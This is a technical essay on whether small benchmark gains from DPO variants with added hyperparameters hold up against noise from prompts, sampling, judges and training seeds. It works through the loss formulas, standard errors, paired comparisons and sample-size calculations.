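# Whether a gain of 1 to 1.5 benchmark points justifies an added hyperparameter in preference optimisation

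## Preference optimisation, its hyperparameters and what a benchmark point is

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training makes the model more likely to produce the better answer and less likely to produce the other. Developers of chat models usually do this late in training, after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers.

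The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023. Researchers have since proposed many variants that change DPO's loss function, the quantity that training minimises. These variants often add a hyperparameter, a number chosen before training starts. The paper introducing a variant then reports that it beats DPO on a chat benchmark, sometimes by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Whether a lead of that size justifies the extra hyperparameter depends on what the hyperparameter does and what a point on these benchmarks consists of.

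### From a preference pair to the DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w (for "winning") and a rejected answer y_l (for "losing"). In most of the experiments discussed here, the preference comes from a model and no human saw the pair. UltraFeedback, the usual public dataset, has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all rated by GPT-4. Its common version pairs the top-rated answer with a random one of the other three. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) also built pairs from the outputs of the model they were about to train. They sampled five answers per prompt, ranked them with a scoring model, and kept the best and the worst.

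The older recipe for learning from such pairs had two stages. Developers trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to move the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can pursue the same objective. They began with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two rewards into a probability of winning:

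$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The best solution to the two-stage problem has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(s(y) + \log Z(x)\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the same model as it stood before preference training. The score s(y) is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give an answer, so it measures how much more likely training has made that answer. Z(x) is hard to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

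$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\, s(y_l) \big)$$

The hyperparameter β controls how far the model may move from its reference. Before the first update the model equals its reference, so s is 0 for both answers, the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the bracket is 0.1 × 10 = 1 with β = 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.31. With β = 0.01 the bracket is only 0.1 and the loss is still 0.64; the gap between the two answers would have to grow from 10 to 100 for the loss to reach 0.31. The weight of a pair in the next update falls as the bracket grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. With a larger β, a pair's weight therefore falls after a smaller change in the model, which keeps the model nearer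 its reference.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Lambert recalls in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO caught on only after a delay, while people worked out the right data and settings, and above all learned that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Meng and colleagues used 0.00002 for supervised fine-tuning and searched between 0.0000003 and 0.000001 for the preference stage, at least twenty times lower. They found that the best rate differs between methods and has a large effect on benchmark scores, so they searched for it separately for each method.

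People can't tell from the training run which hyperparameter values are right. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, with DPO at several values of β. The training curves looked much alike, and so did the scores on held-out data of the same kind. But on a chat benchmark only β = 0.01 did reasonably well, and some of the other values left the model worse than it was before preference training. So in practice people choose β by running benchmarks.

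### How a variant comes by another hyperparameter

Lambert lists several complaints about DPO that have led to variants. DPO treats every preference pair alike, although some preferences are strong and others slight. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answer can fall, as long as that of the rejected answer falls further. The reference model takes up memory. A remedy usually adds a term to the loss, and someone has to choose that term's weight or size.

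SimPO is the best-known case, and many later papers use it as the baseline in place of DPO. Meng and colleagues objected that DPO optimises a ratio to the reference model, while no reference model is present when the finished model writes an answer. They replaced the ratio with the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and dropped the reference model. They also demanded a margin γ between the two answers:

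$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,] - \gamma \big), \qquad g(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

where |y| is the length of the answer in tokens and βg(y) is its reward. The preferred answer's reward now has to exceed the other's by γ before the loss falls to the level that DPO reaches with no gap at all. As γ grows, the win rate first rises and then falls, so the value matters, and it does not carry over well: across four training setups Meng and colleagues ended up with 1.6, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.4. They concede in their limitations that γ needs manual tuning.

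They also measured what γ contributes by setting it to zero. When they started from a Mistral-7B they had fine-tuned themselves (the "Base" setup), the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped from 21.5% to 16.8%. When they started from the chat version Mistral had released (the "Instruct" setup), it dropped from 32.1% to 30.9%, so the measured benefit of the added hyperparameter in that setup was 1.2 points.

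R-DPO keeps the DPO loss and adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) inside the bracket, to stop the model from learning that longer is better. When the preferred answer is the longer one, this term is positive, the loss is already lower, and the pair counts for less. (Printed versions of the formula disagree. Meng and colleagues give the term a plus sign, and a later comparison table gives it a minus sign, which would reward length. Only the plus sign fits the method's purpose.)

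Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the later table in *α-DPO*. They started from SimPO and made the margin vary from pair to pair. Their margin is γ + αM*, where M* measures how far the model has already moved from its reference in favour of the preferred answer, compared with the average pair. With α = 0, the method is SimPO. They recommend α = 0.05 as a default, though only two of their four reported results used it and the other two used 0.2. Like Meng and colleagues, they list the manual tuning of the new hyperparameter as a limitation.

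Other variants are meant to reduce the tuning. ε-DPO fixes the starting value of β at 0.01 and can shift it slightly up or down for each pair, by an amount that depends on a new setting, ε. RMiPO, the method of Liao and colleagues, computes SimPO's margin for each pair from the model's own probabilities and keeps it between bounds of 0.3 and 1.6. The table below compares these methods. The search values for DPO, SimPO and R-DPO come from Meng and colleagues, those for α-DPO from Wu and colleagues, and the last two rows from Liao and colleagues.

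| Method | Change to the loss | Setting and values tried | Status of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | the baseline's own |
| SimPO | average log-probability, no reference model, fixed margin | γ: six values from 0.3 to 1.6 | added to β, which moves to 2.0 or 2.5 |
| R-DPO | length term | α: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | added to β |
| α-DPO | margin that differs by pair | α: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | added to SimPO's β and γ; suggested default 0.05 |
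| ε-DPO | β that differs by pair | ε: 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | replaces β, which stays at 0.01 |
| RMiPO | margin computed for each pair | bounds 0.3 and 1.6 | replace γ; fixed at defaults, as is β at 2.0 |

The last column depends on the baseline. Against SimPO, α-DPO has one extra hyperparameter; against DPO it has two.

A hyperparameter left at a fixed default can also affect the score. Liao and colleagues present RMiPO as needing no manual tuning beyond the learning rate, and they tested other bounds to show that the choice hardly matters. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, the win rate was 49.1% with the default bounds, 50.4% with bounds of 0 and 2, and 47.5% with bounds of 1.0 and 1.2. They call these fluctuations minor, but the 1.3-point difference between the first two is more than twice RMiPO's 0.6-point lead over its closest rival in the same setup.

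### Three chat benchmarks and their judges

Papers on preference optimisation mostly report scores from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. All three replace human raters with a judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers or, on MT-Bench, scores a single answer. The details below are those Meng and colleagues give for their 2024 experiments.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts drawn from five datasets. The model under test answers each prompt, and the judge compares its answer with a baseline answer. The same version of GPT-4 Turbo (the 1106 preview) is the judge and writes the baseline answers. Papers often call it the reference model in this second role, but it is unrelated to the reference model in the DPO loss. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer. DPO and its variant are each tested against this baseline rather than against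 each other, and readers compare the two win rates.

AlpacaEval 2 reports a raw win rate, which is the share of wins, and a length-controlled win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second because a model could raise its raw win rate by writing longer answers. *RainbowPO* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation. For each model, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these predictions with the effect of length removed. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes by human users, from 0.93 to 0.98.

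Whether a method shows an appreciable gain can depend on whether the score is length-controlled or raw. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Wu and colleagues report that α-DPO leads SimPO by 2.8 points on the length-controlled score and by 0.1 on the raw score.

Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, mostly technical problems. GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against those of an older GPT-4 (version 0314), and the score is again a win rate. Meng and colleagues used version 0.1 of the benchmark and reported the win rate without correcting for length. Wu and colleagues also reported length-controlled and style-controlled win rates.

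MT-Bench is much smaller, with 80 questions in eight categories. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it with another model's, and the benchmark reports the average, so gains are not in percentage points. It also separates methods poorly. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ten models that Meng and colleagues compared all scored between 7.9 and 8.3 with GPT-4 as judge, while their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 26.0% to 44.7%. The choice of judge affects the average far more than the choice of method does. The same DPO-trained Mistral-7B scored 7.3 with GPT-4 as judge and 5.9 with GPT-4 Turbo.

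At least some of these benchmarks were still in use in 2026. Liao and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the MT-Bench judge, and replace Arena-Hard with six tasks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They write that they tuned every baseline extensively, but all sixteen of their AlpacaEval 2 win rates for DPO and SimPO match those Meng and colleagues published two years earlier to the decimal. New training runs would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so these were probably taken from the earlier paper. If so, the judge was the GPT-4 Turbo preview used in the original experiments.

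Comparing scores across papers is risky because results for the same method differ a good deal. Meng and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 26.8% for DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues, who started from the same named model and used the SimPO team's training data, report 20.3%. They say they had to rerun SimPO because the released models had been updated, which may explain part of the gap. Sampling settings can also differ. Meng and colleagues generated AlpacaEval 2 answers at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the model (higher temperatures make word choice more random), while Zhao and colleagues used 0.7 throughout, with a tight limit on unlikely words. A difference of 1.3 points is informative only if the same people trained and scored both models in the same way.

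### Points, prompts and a running example

One point on AlpacaEval 2 is 1% of 805 prompts, or about eight. A gain of 1 to 1.5 points therefore means that a net 8 to 12 prompts changed from a loss to a win. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the same gain is 5 to 7.5 prompts. This conversion holds for raw win rates when each prompt is scored as a win or a loss. A length-controlled win rate is an average of predicted probabilities, so one point does not correspond to eight particular prompts, but the conversion is still a useful guide to scale. On MT-Bench, the nearest equivalent to one point is a rise of 0.1 in the average score, equal to one extra mark on eight of the 80 questions.

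Published tables include gains this small. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in the Base setup, R-DPO won 17.2% on Arena-Hard and DPO 15.9%, a lead of 1.3 points, or six to seven prompts. In the same setup, R-DPO trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates of 17.6% against 18.2% length-controlled and 14.4% against 15.5% raw. A paper that reported only Arena-Hard could have presented R-DPO's α as an improvement. Wu and colleagues' smallest length-controlled lead over SimPO is 1.0 point, on Gemma-2-9B (73.4% against 72.4%). On that model, plain DPO had a higher raw win rate than either method.

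Published cases differ in too many ways at once to serve for working through the arithmetic, so an invented one with fixed numbers will do that. A team tunes DPO and gets a model that wins 40.0% of 805 prompts. The team then trains a variant with one added hyperparameter, tries five values of it, and reports the best, which wins 41.3%. There is one training run per configuration, and the judge gives one win-or-loss verdict per prompt. DPO has won 322 prompts and the variant about ten more. (Exactly 41.3% would be 332.5 prompts, which no real count can produce; the half prompt makes no difference to anything that follows.)

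The ten-prompt difference does not establish that the variant is the better method or that its hyperparameter is worth having. It may be only noise in the benchmark. Another 805 prompts of the same kind, or a second set of answers and verdicts on these, would give somewhat different totals, which is why Meng and colleagues print error figures beside their win rates. The training runs vary too. Each has a training seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data, and a different seed gives a different model even when every hyperparameter stays the same. With one run per configuration, the team cannot tell how much of the 1.3 points a change of seed alone would have produced.

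The variant was also tried with five values of a hyperparameter that DPO does not have, and the best of five noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. Even if the gain holds up after accounting for all this, it may not mean that users would prefer the variant's answers, because a judge's preference is a proxy for theirs and judges have biases, including one towards long answers. Anyone who adopts the variant also has to find a good value for the new hyperparameter on their own model and data, and each value they try takes another training run.

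## Testing the gain against noise in the prompts, the answers and the judge

A lead of ten prompts means little without knowing how much win rates vary by chance. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited number of similar prompts would give. In the invented example, the standard error is larger than the gain.

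### The standard error of a win rate and of a difference

Give each prompt a score of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let p be the share of wins over all prompts of this kind. A single score lies 1 − p above p with probability p, and lies p below it with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance from p, called the variance, is therefore

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The mean of N independent scores has a variance N times smaller, and the standard error is the square root of that:

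$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

DPO's win rate of 40.0% on 805 prompts has a standard error of √(0.24/805), or 1.73 points, and the variant's win rate of 41.3% has a standard error of 1.74 points. If each model had answered its own set of 805 prompts, the two variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √(1.73² + 1.74²), or 2.45 points. The gain of 1.3 points is about half that standard error.

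But both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy to win and others nearly hopeless, so the two models tend to win and lose together, and an unusually hard set would pull both scores down without changing the gap much. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by working with the difference between the models on each prompt:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{V_A + V_B - 2\rho\sqrt{V_A V_B}}{N}}$$

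Here V_A and V_B are the variances p(1 − p) of the two models. The correlation ρ is 0 if the models' results on a prompt are unrelated, and close to 1 if they win almost exactly the same prompts. With ρ = 0.5 the standard error falls to 1.73 points, and the gain's z-score (its ratio to the standard error) is 0.75. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 1.3 points in either direction about 45% of the time. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from −2.1 to +4.7 points.

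With a correlation of 0.5, the models have different results on about 194 of the 805 prompts, with the variant winning 102 of them and DPO 92. A fair coin tossed 194 times would often give a split at least this uneven. A ten-prompt lead would reach the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors only if the models differed on about 26 prompts or fewer.

The formulas above apply to raw win rates. A length-controlled win rate comes from a regression, so the team estimates its error with the bootstrap instead. The team draws 805 prompts at random from the original 805, allowing repeats, then refits the regression and recomputes the difference. After a thousand rounds, the standard deviation of the differences estimates the standard error.

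### What the printed error covers

The prompts, the model's answers and the judge's verdicts could each have turned out differently, and each adds a part to the variance of a single score:

$$p(1-p) = V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{answer}} + V_{\text{verdict}}$$

V_prompt is the variance across prompts in the model's chance of winning. V_answer is the extra variance from sampling an answer, and V_verdict is the extra variance from the judge once both answers are fixed. Every model tested is compared with the same GPT-4 Turbo answer to a given prompt, so that answer counts as part of the prompt.

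AlpacaEval computes its reported standard error from the spread of the 805 scores. Each score comes from one prompt, one sampled answer and one verdict, so the spread includes noise from all three. But AlpacaEval computes this error for each model separately, which leaves out the correlation between two models' scores that a paired comparison needs. The error also doesn't measure variation between training seeds or a bias that shifts all verdicts the same way, such as a judge's bias toward long answers.

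Some teams run the whole benchmark several times and report the spread of the totals. This spread excludes V_prompt, because every run uses the same prompts. It also poorly estimates the noise it does capture. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) simulated five runs on 100 questions and found that the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of one from the individual results.

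### Wang's measurements

Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured the noise in language model evaluations. He collected question-by-question results on many benchmarks and computed the paired variance for every pair of models, more than 100,000 pairs. Where he had several answers to each question, he also split the variance into prompt noise and sampling noise. For MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, he had about a thousand answers per problem from each model. For the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, he used leaderboard submissions with one attempt per problem.

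On most benchmarks the paired variance was close to the variance of a single model:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) \approx p(1-p), \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \text{SE}_A$$

This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5, which is where the figure in the running example comes from. Readers of papers can therefore use the error printed beside one model's score as an estimate of the error of the difference. If the baseline's score lies inside the variant's 95% interval, a paired test would probably not have found a difference.

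Wang explains the rule with a simple model of question difficulty. It assumes that two equally good models have the same chance of success on any given question, and that this chance follows a U-shaped distribution across questions, Beta(p, 1 − p), with many questions the models almost always get wrong and many they almost always get right. With p = 0.4, a single model's variance of 0.24 splits into 0.12 from the questions and 0.12 from sampling. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the question part, because the models share it. The sampling parts are independent, so they add up to 0.24 again.

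He also found that sampling noise usually exceeds prompt noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. It was about a sixth of the sampling error in an experiment on SWE-bench Verified that compared two training runs started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). The runs could not be distinguished in an unpaired analysis, but they were 1.7 standard errors apart in a paired one. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints increased the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

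The split between sampling noise and prompt noise depends on how the model samples its answers. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from sampling at a temperature of 0.8 and from the prompts at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. The temperatures that Meng and colleagues used on AlpacaEval 2 allow sampling noise, but people often run Arena-Hard with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word. Asking again then returns much the same answer, so averaging over repeated answers can't reduce the noise.

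### Whether the rule holds for a judge's verdicts

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and he leaves open whether the findings carry over to other evaluations. There is some reason to expect a lower correlation in judge win rates. Most models fail a hard mathematics problem every time, but a request for travel advice rarely has a clear winner, so a model's chance of winning may be closer to 50% on many prompts. In that case there would be less prompt noise to cancel and more sampling noise. Wang saw something similar on multiple-choice tests, where the paired variance moved towards the value for unrelated models when the models tested were close to guessing.

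However, DPO and its variant start from the same model and learn from the same preference pairs, so they resemble each other more than two leaderboard entries do. Wang expects pairing to reduce noise more in such controlled experiments.

The exact correlation makes little difference in the running example. A correlation of 0.3 would give a standard error of 2.0 points and one of 0.7 would give 1.3, so the gain would be between 0.6 and 1.0 standard errors. A team that has run both models can calculate the correlation from its two lists of verdicts instead of guessing it.

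### Errors in recent papers and the judge's repeatability

Three recent papers are typical of what is published. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) changes SimPO so that it trains only on tokens to which the model gives a below-average probability. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) derives a family of losses, BPO, that includes DPO as a special case. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents MixDPO, which uses DPO on clear preference pairs and ordinary supervised fine-tuning on close ones. The last column of the table applies the formula for win-or-loss scores.

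| Paper | Model and benchmark | Raw win rate | Printed error | Error by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 42.3% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Yoon and colleagues | ConfPO, Mistral-7B Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.7% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | BPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 51.5% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | BPO, Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 20.9% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
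| Kim and colleagues | BPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 38.0% | 95% interval 35.5 to 39.7 (about 1.1) | 2.2 |
| Pang and colleagues | MixDPO, Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.7% | none in the main results table | 1.7 |

An AlpacaEval 2 win rate near 40% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 1.7 points, which is larger than most gains of 1 to 1.5 points. The papers label the column of these errors "standard deviation", but the values are standard errors of the raw win rate. They don't apply to the length-controlled score, which is often the main reported result.

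Published standard errors also need checking. Yoon and colleagues report a standard error of 1.5 points for a model that wins 13.8% of prompts, but 805 scores between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard error above about 1.2. Their Arena-Hard interval for ConfPO is 15.1 to 18.0 in all four training setups, even though the scores range from 16.9% to 32.8%, so someone probably copied the interval from one row into the others. The BPO interval on Arena-Hard is about half as wide as expected from 500 win-or-loss verdicts. On Arena-Hard, the judge compares the answers to each prompt twice, once in each order, and an interval is too narrow if it counts the two verdicts as independent.

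On AlpacaEval 2, the errors in the BPO rows fall below the formula's values for a better reason, and they allow a rough estimate of how often the judge would reverse its verdict. Kim and colleagues followed the evaluation settings of Meng and colleagues, which Yoon and colleagues identify as AlpacaEval's weighted configuration. This configuration records the probability that the judge gives to each verdict, say 0.7, instead of a win or loss. If the judge drew its verdict at random with that probability, q, the verdict on the pair would have a variance of q(1 − q), and two separate draws would disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The recorded scores leave this variance out, so its average over all pairs equals p(1 − p) minus the variance of the recorded scores.

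For BPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and the printed error implies a variance of 0.18. The difference of 0.07 means that two verdicts on the same text would disagree for about 14% of prompts (11% to 16%, given the rounding of the printed error). The Mistral-7B row gives about 6%. These indirect estimates only cover repeated verdicts from the same judge on the same text. Changing the order of the answers or the judge's instructions could alter more verdicts. A team can measure the rate for its own judge by submitting every pair twice.

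In the running example, a reversal rate of 10% would mean that the judge adds 0.05 to each model's variance, out of a total of 0.24, and 0.10 to the variance of the difference. Recording probabilities instead of single verdicts would remove this judge noise at no extra cost. That would reduce the standard error from 1.73 to 1.32 points, but the gain would still be only about one standard error.

A lead of this size can disappear when the same models are scored again. Among the Mistral-7B Base models that Meng and colleagues released, the one trained with a DPO variant called KTO had a length-controlled win rate of 13.1%, against 11.8% for one trained with another variant, IPO. Yoon and colleagues rescored the same released models with GPT-4 Turbo set to return plain verdicts, and KTO went from leading by 1.3 points to trailing by 0.4, with 12.8% against IPO's 13.2%.

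### The smallest gain the benchmark can detect

A result that misses the threshold doesn't show that the gain is zero, since the test may be too weak to find it. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. The measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To do so four times out of five, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher:

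$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84)\times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times 1.73 \approx 4.8 \text{ points}$$

One comparison on AlpacaEval 2 can reliably detect gains of about five points or more. If the variant's true advantage is 1.3 points, the result will be statistically significant only about 12% of the time. A significant result requires a measured gap of at least 3.4 points, so significant results exaggerate the size of the gain by a factor of 2.6 or more, and a few have the wrong sign.

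Solving the formula for the number of prompts gives

$$N = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.24}{0.013^2} \approx 11{,}000$$

or about fourteen AlpacaEvals. Without pairing it would take about 22,000. Smaller test sets fare worse. Kim and colleagues, for instance, also compare methods on dialogue, where GPT-4 judges answers to 100 prompts. BPO's best version beats the dataset's preferred answers 57.0% of the time, against 48.5% for DPO. With an error near 5 points, even that 8.5-point lead falls short of two standard errors.

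Sampling several answers per prompt is the cheaper way to gain precision if new prompts are scarce. With K answers from each model to every prompt, each with its own verdict, the sampling noise shrinks and the prompt noise stays:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{D + S/K}{N}}$$

D is the part of the difference's variance that comes from prompts, and S is the part that comes from answers and verdicts. How much K helps depends on the relative size of D and S. The table holds D + S at 0.24 and shows the minimum detectable effect, in points, on 805 prompts. The second and third rows use the ratios that Wang found on MATH500 and in the SWE-bench experiment.

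| Standard error from prompts, relative to that from sampling | 1 answer | 5 answers | 20 answers | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| one half | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| one sixth | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

A set of 805 prompts is enough for a gain of 1.3 points only in the last row, and then only with about twenty answers per prompt from each model, or 32,000 verdicts. In the first two rows, no number of answers is enough. Nobody knows in advance which row applies to a chat benchmark, but a team can find out by running a pilot with five answers per prompt. The team averages each model's results on each prompt, takes the variance of the differences between the two models' averages, and subtracts S/5 to remove the sampling noise that remains after averaging five answers. Wang found that without this subtraction, his estimates of prompt noise from five answers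 were off by around 70%.

With enough answers averaged, a difference of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant if it is consistent across prompts. Wang notes that one then needs a separate standard for whether a difference is large enough to matter.

### Pooling results across models and benchmarks

A paper usually reports results for several models on two or three benchmarks. If the variant comes out ahead in nearly every comparison, the small gains can still be convincing together, even though none of them is alone.

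Wang recommends combining z-scores. With k tests of equal weight,

$$z_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Suppose the variant in the running example also gained 1.3 points on Arena-Hard, from a similar starting level. With only 500 prompts, that gain is 0.6 standard errors. Pooling it with the 0.75 from AlpacaEval 2 gives a z-score of 0.95. Weighting each test by the square root of its number of prompts, so that every prompt counts equally, barely changes this result. Seven independent tests with a z-score of 0.75 each would give a pooled z-score just above 1.96. For an 80% chance of passing 1.96 when the true gain is 1.3 points on each test, the team would need about fourteen tests, which again amounts to 11,000 prompts.

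Yoon and colleagues compare ConfPO with SimPO in four training setups, using Arena-Hard and the raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. ConfPO leads in all twelve comparisons, but they are not independent, because the two AlpacaEval scores come from the same verdicts and all three scores in a setup describe the same two trained models. If each of the four pairs of models is treated as one fair coin toss, ConfPO would lead in all four by chance once in 16 attempts, compared with once in 4,096 for twelve independent tosses.

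The length-controlled leads are 1.8, 2.1, 1.3 and 0.3 points, an average of 1.4. If the formula for raw win rates roughly fits their errors, the z-scores are about 1.1, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.2, and the pooled z-score is 1.7. As the defenders say, the pooled result is stronger evidence than any one of the four, but it is still below the 1.96 threshold.

Even 1.7 assumes that the four tests are independent. They use the same 805 prompts, and if ConfPO happens to suit those prompts better than others of the kind, it will do so in every setup. When the errors of any two tests have a correlation r, the pooled score becomes

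$$z_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{z_1 + \dots + z_k}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,r}}$$

Shared prompts can raise r to at most D/(D + S), the share of prompt noise in the variance of the difference, because each model samples its answers separately. If the standard error from prompts is half of that from sampling, this maximum is 0.2. At r = 0.2, ConfPO's pooled score drops from 1.7 to 1.3. With z-scores of 0.75 and the same r, the pooled score can never exceed 0.75/√0.2, or about 1.7, however many base models the team adds, so new prompts would help more than another model tested on the old ones.

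If the judge shared by all the tests favours some habit that the variant encourages, every test errs in the same direction, and pooling them makes the mistaken result look more certain. The same happens if the variant has any other advantage in every setup, such as more extensive tuning.

Wang also advises looking at the separate z-scores before combining them. In Pang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, MixDPO raises the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 16.8% to 36.7% but lowers the Arena-Hard win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%. By the paired rule, the gain is about thirteen standard errors and the drop about two. Pooling them would give a z-score above 7 and hide that the method seems to help on one kind of prompt and hurt on another.

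## Testing the gain against variation between training runs

The tests in the previous section compare two finished models. With enough prompts, they could show that a team's variant model beats its DPO model, but not that the variant is the better method, because retraining with either method would produce a different model. The seed standard deviation measures how much scores vary when a team retrains the same configuration with different seeds. Published values range from under one point to about five, and even near the low end, one run per method is too few to detect a gain of 1.3 points reliably.

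### What a training seed changes

DPO starts from an existing model and a fixed set of preference pairs, so the seed mainly sets the order in which training goes through the pairs. Each update depends on the weights left by earlier updates, so a different order produces different final weights and different answers to some prompts. Many teams train with LoRA, which keeps the model's own weights fixed and learns small added matrices, and the seed then also sets the random starting values of those matrices. In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers during training, and the seed influences which answers it learns from.

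An error bar over prompts leaves out variation between training runs. The bootstrap, for example, redraws the prompts but scores the same two models each time. Suppose the DPO run in the running example scored 1.5 points below DPO's average across runs. Every redraw would include that same model, so the bootstrap would overstate the variant's gain by 1.5 points. Adding prompts would not correct this, because it would only measure the same model more precisely.

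Training again with new seeds on the same preference pairs also misses variation in the pairs themselves. Meng and colleagues built some of their pairs from five sampled answers per prompt, and sampling those answers again would have given a different training set.

### How many runs a gain of 1.3 points needs

Suppose a team trains each method n times, and the scores of one method have a seed standard deviation σ. The mean of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detection, the true gain δ again has to be 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

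$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2, \qquad z_{\alpha/2}=1.96,\quad z_\beta=0.84$$

The number grows with the square of σ/δ, so halving the gain quadruples the runs.

This formula gives too few runs when n is small. The factor 1.96 is right only if the team already knows σ. A team that estimates σ from the same few runs needs a higher threshold from the t distribution, which is 2.45 standard errors with four runs per method and 2.78 with three. Adding one run per method to the formula's answer comes close to the exact number. For example, at σ = 0.6, a team would detect a gain of 1.3 points about 72% of the time with four runs per method and about 85% of the time with five.

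| Seed standard deviation (points) | Runs per method, by the formula | Runs per method, corrected | Smallest gain three runs per method can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 21 | 22 | 4.6 |
| 2.27 | 48 | 49 | 7.0 |

The seed standard deviation overlaps with the noise in the previous section. A team finds σ by scoring several runs on the same prompts. The scores differ partly because some runs are better than others, and partly because each run's answers and verdicts could have come out differently. So σ already contains the sampling noise, and only the prompt noise D remains to be added:

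$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{D}{N} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

In the running example, N is 805 and n is 1. If the standard error from prompts is half the standard error from sampling, as Wang found on MATH500, D is 0.048. A σ of 1.5 points then gives the difference a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 1.73 when the two models are treated as fixed. The gain is therefore under 0.6 standard errors instead of 0.75. With a σ of 2.27 points, it is 0.4 standard errors.

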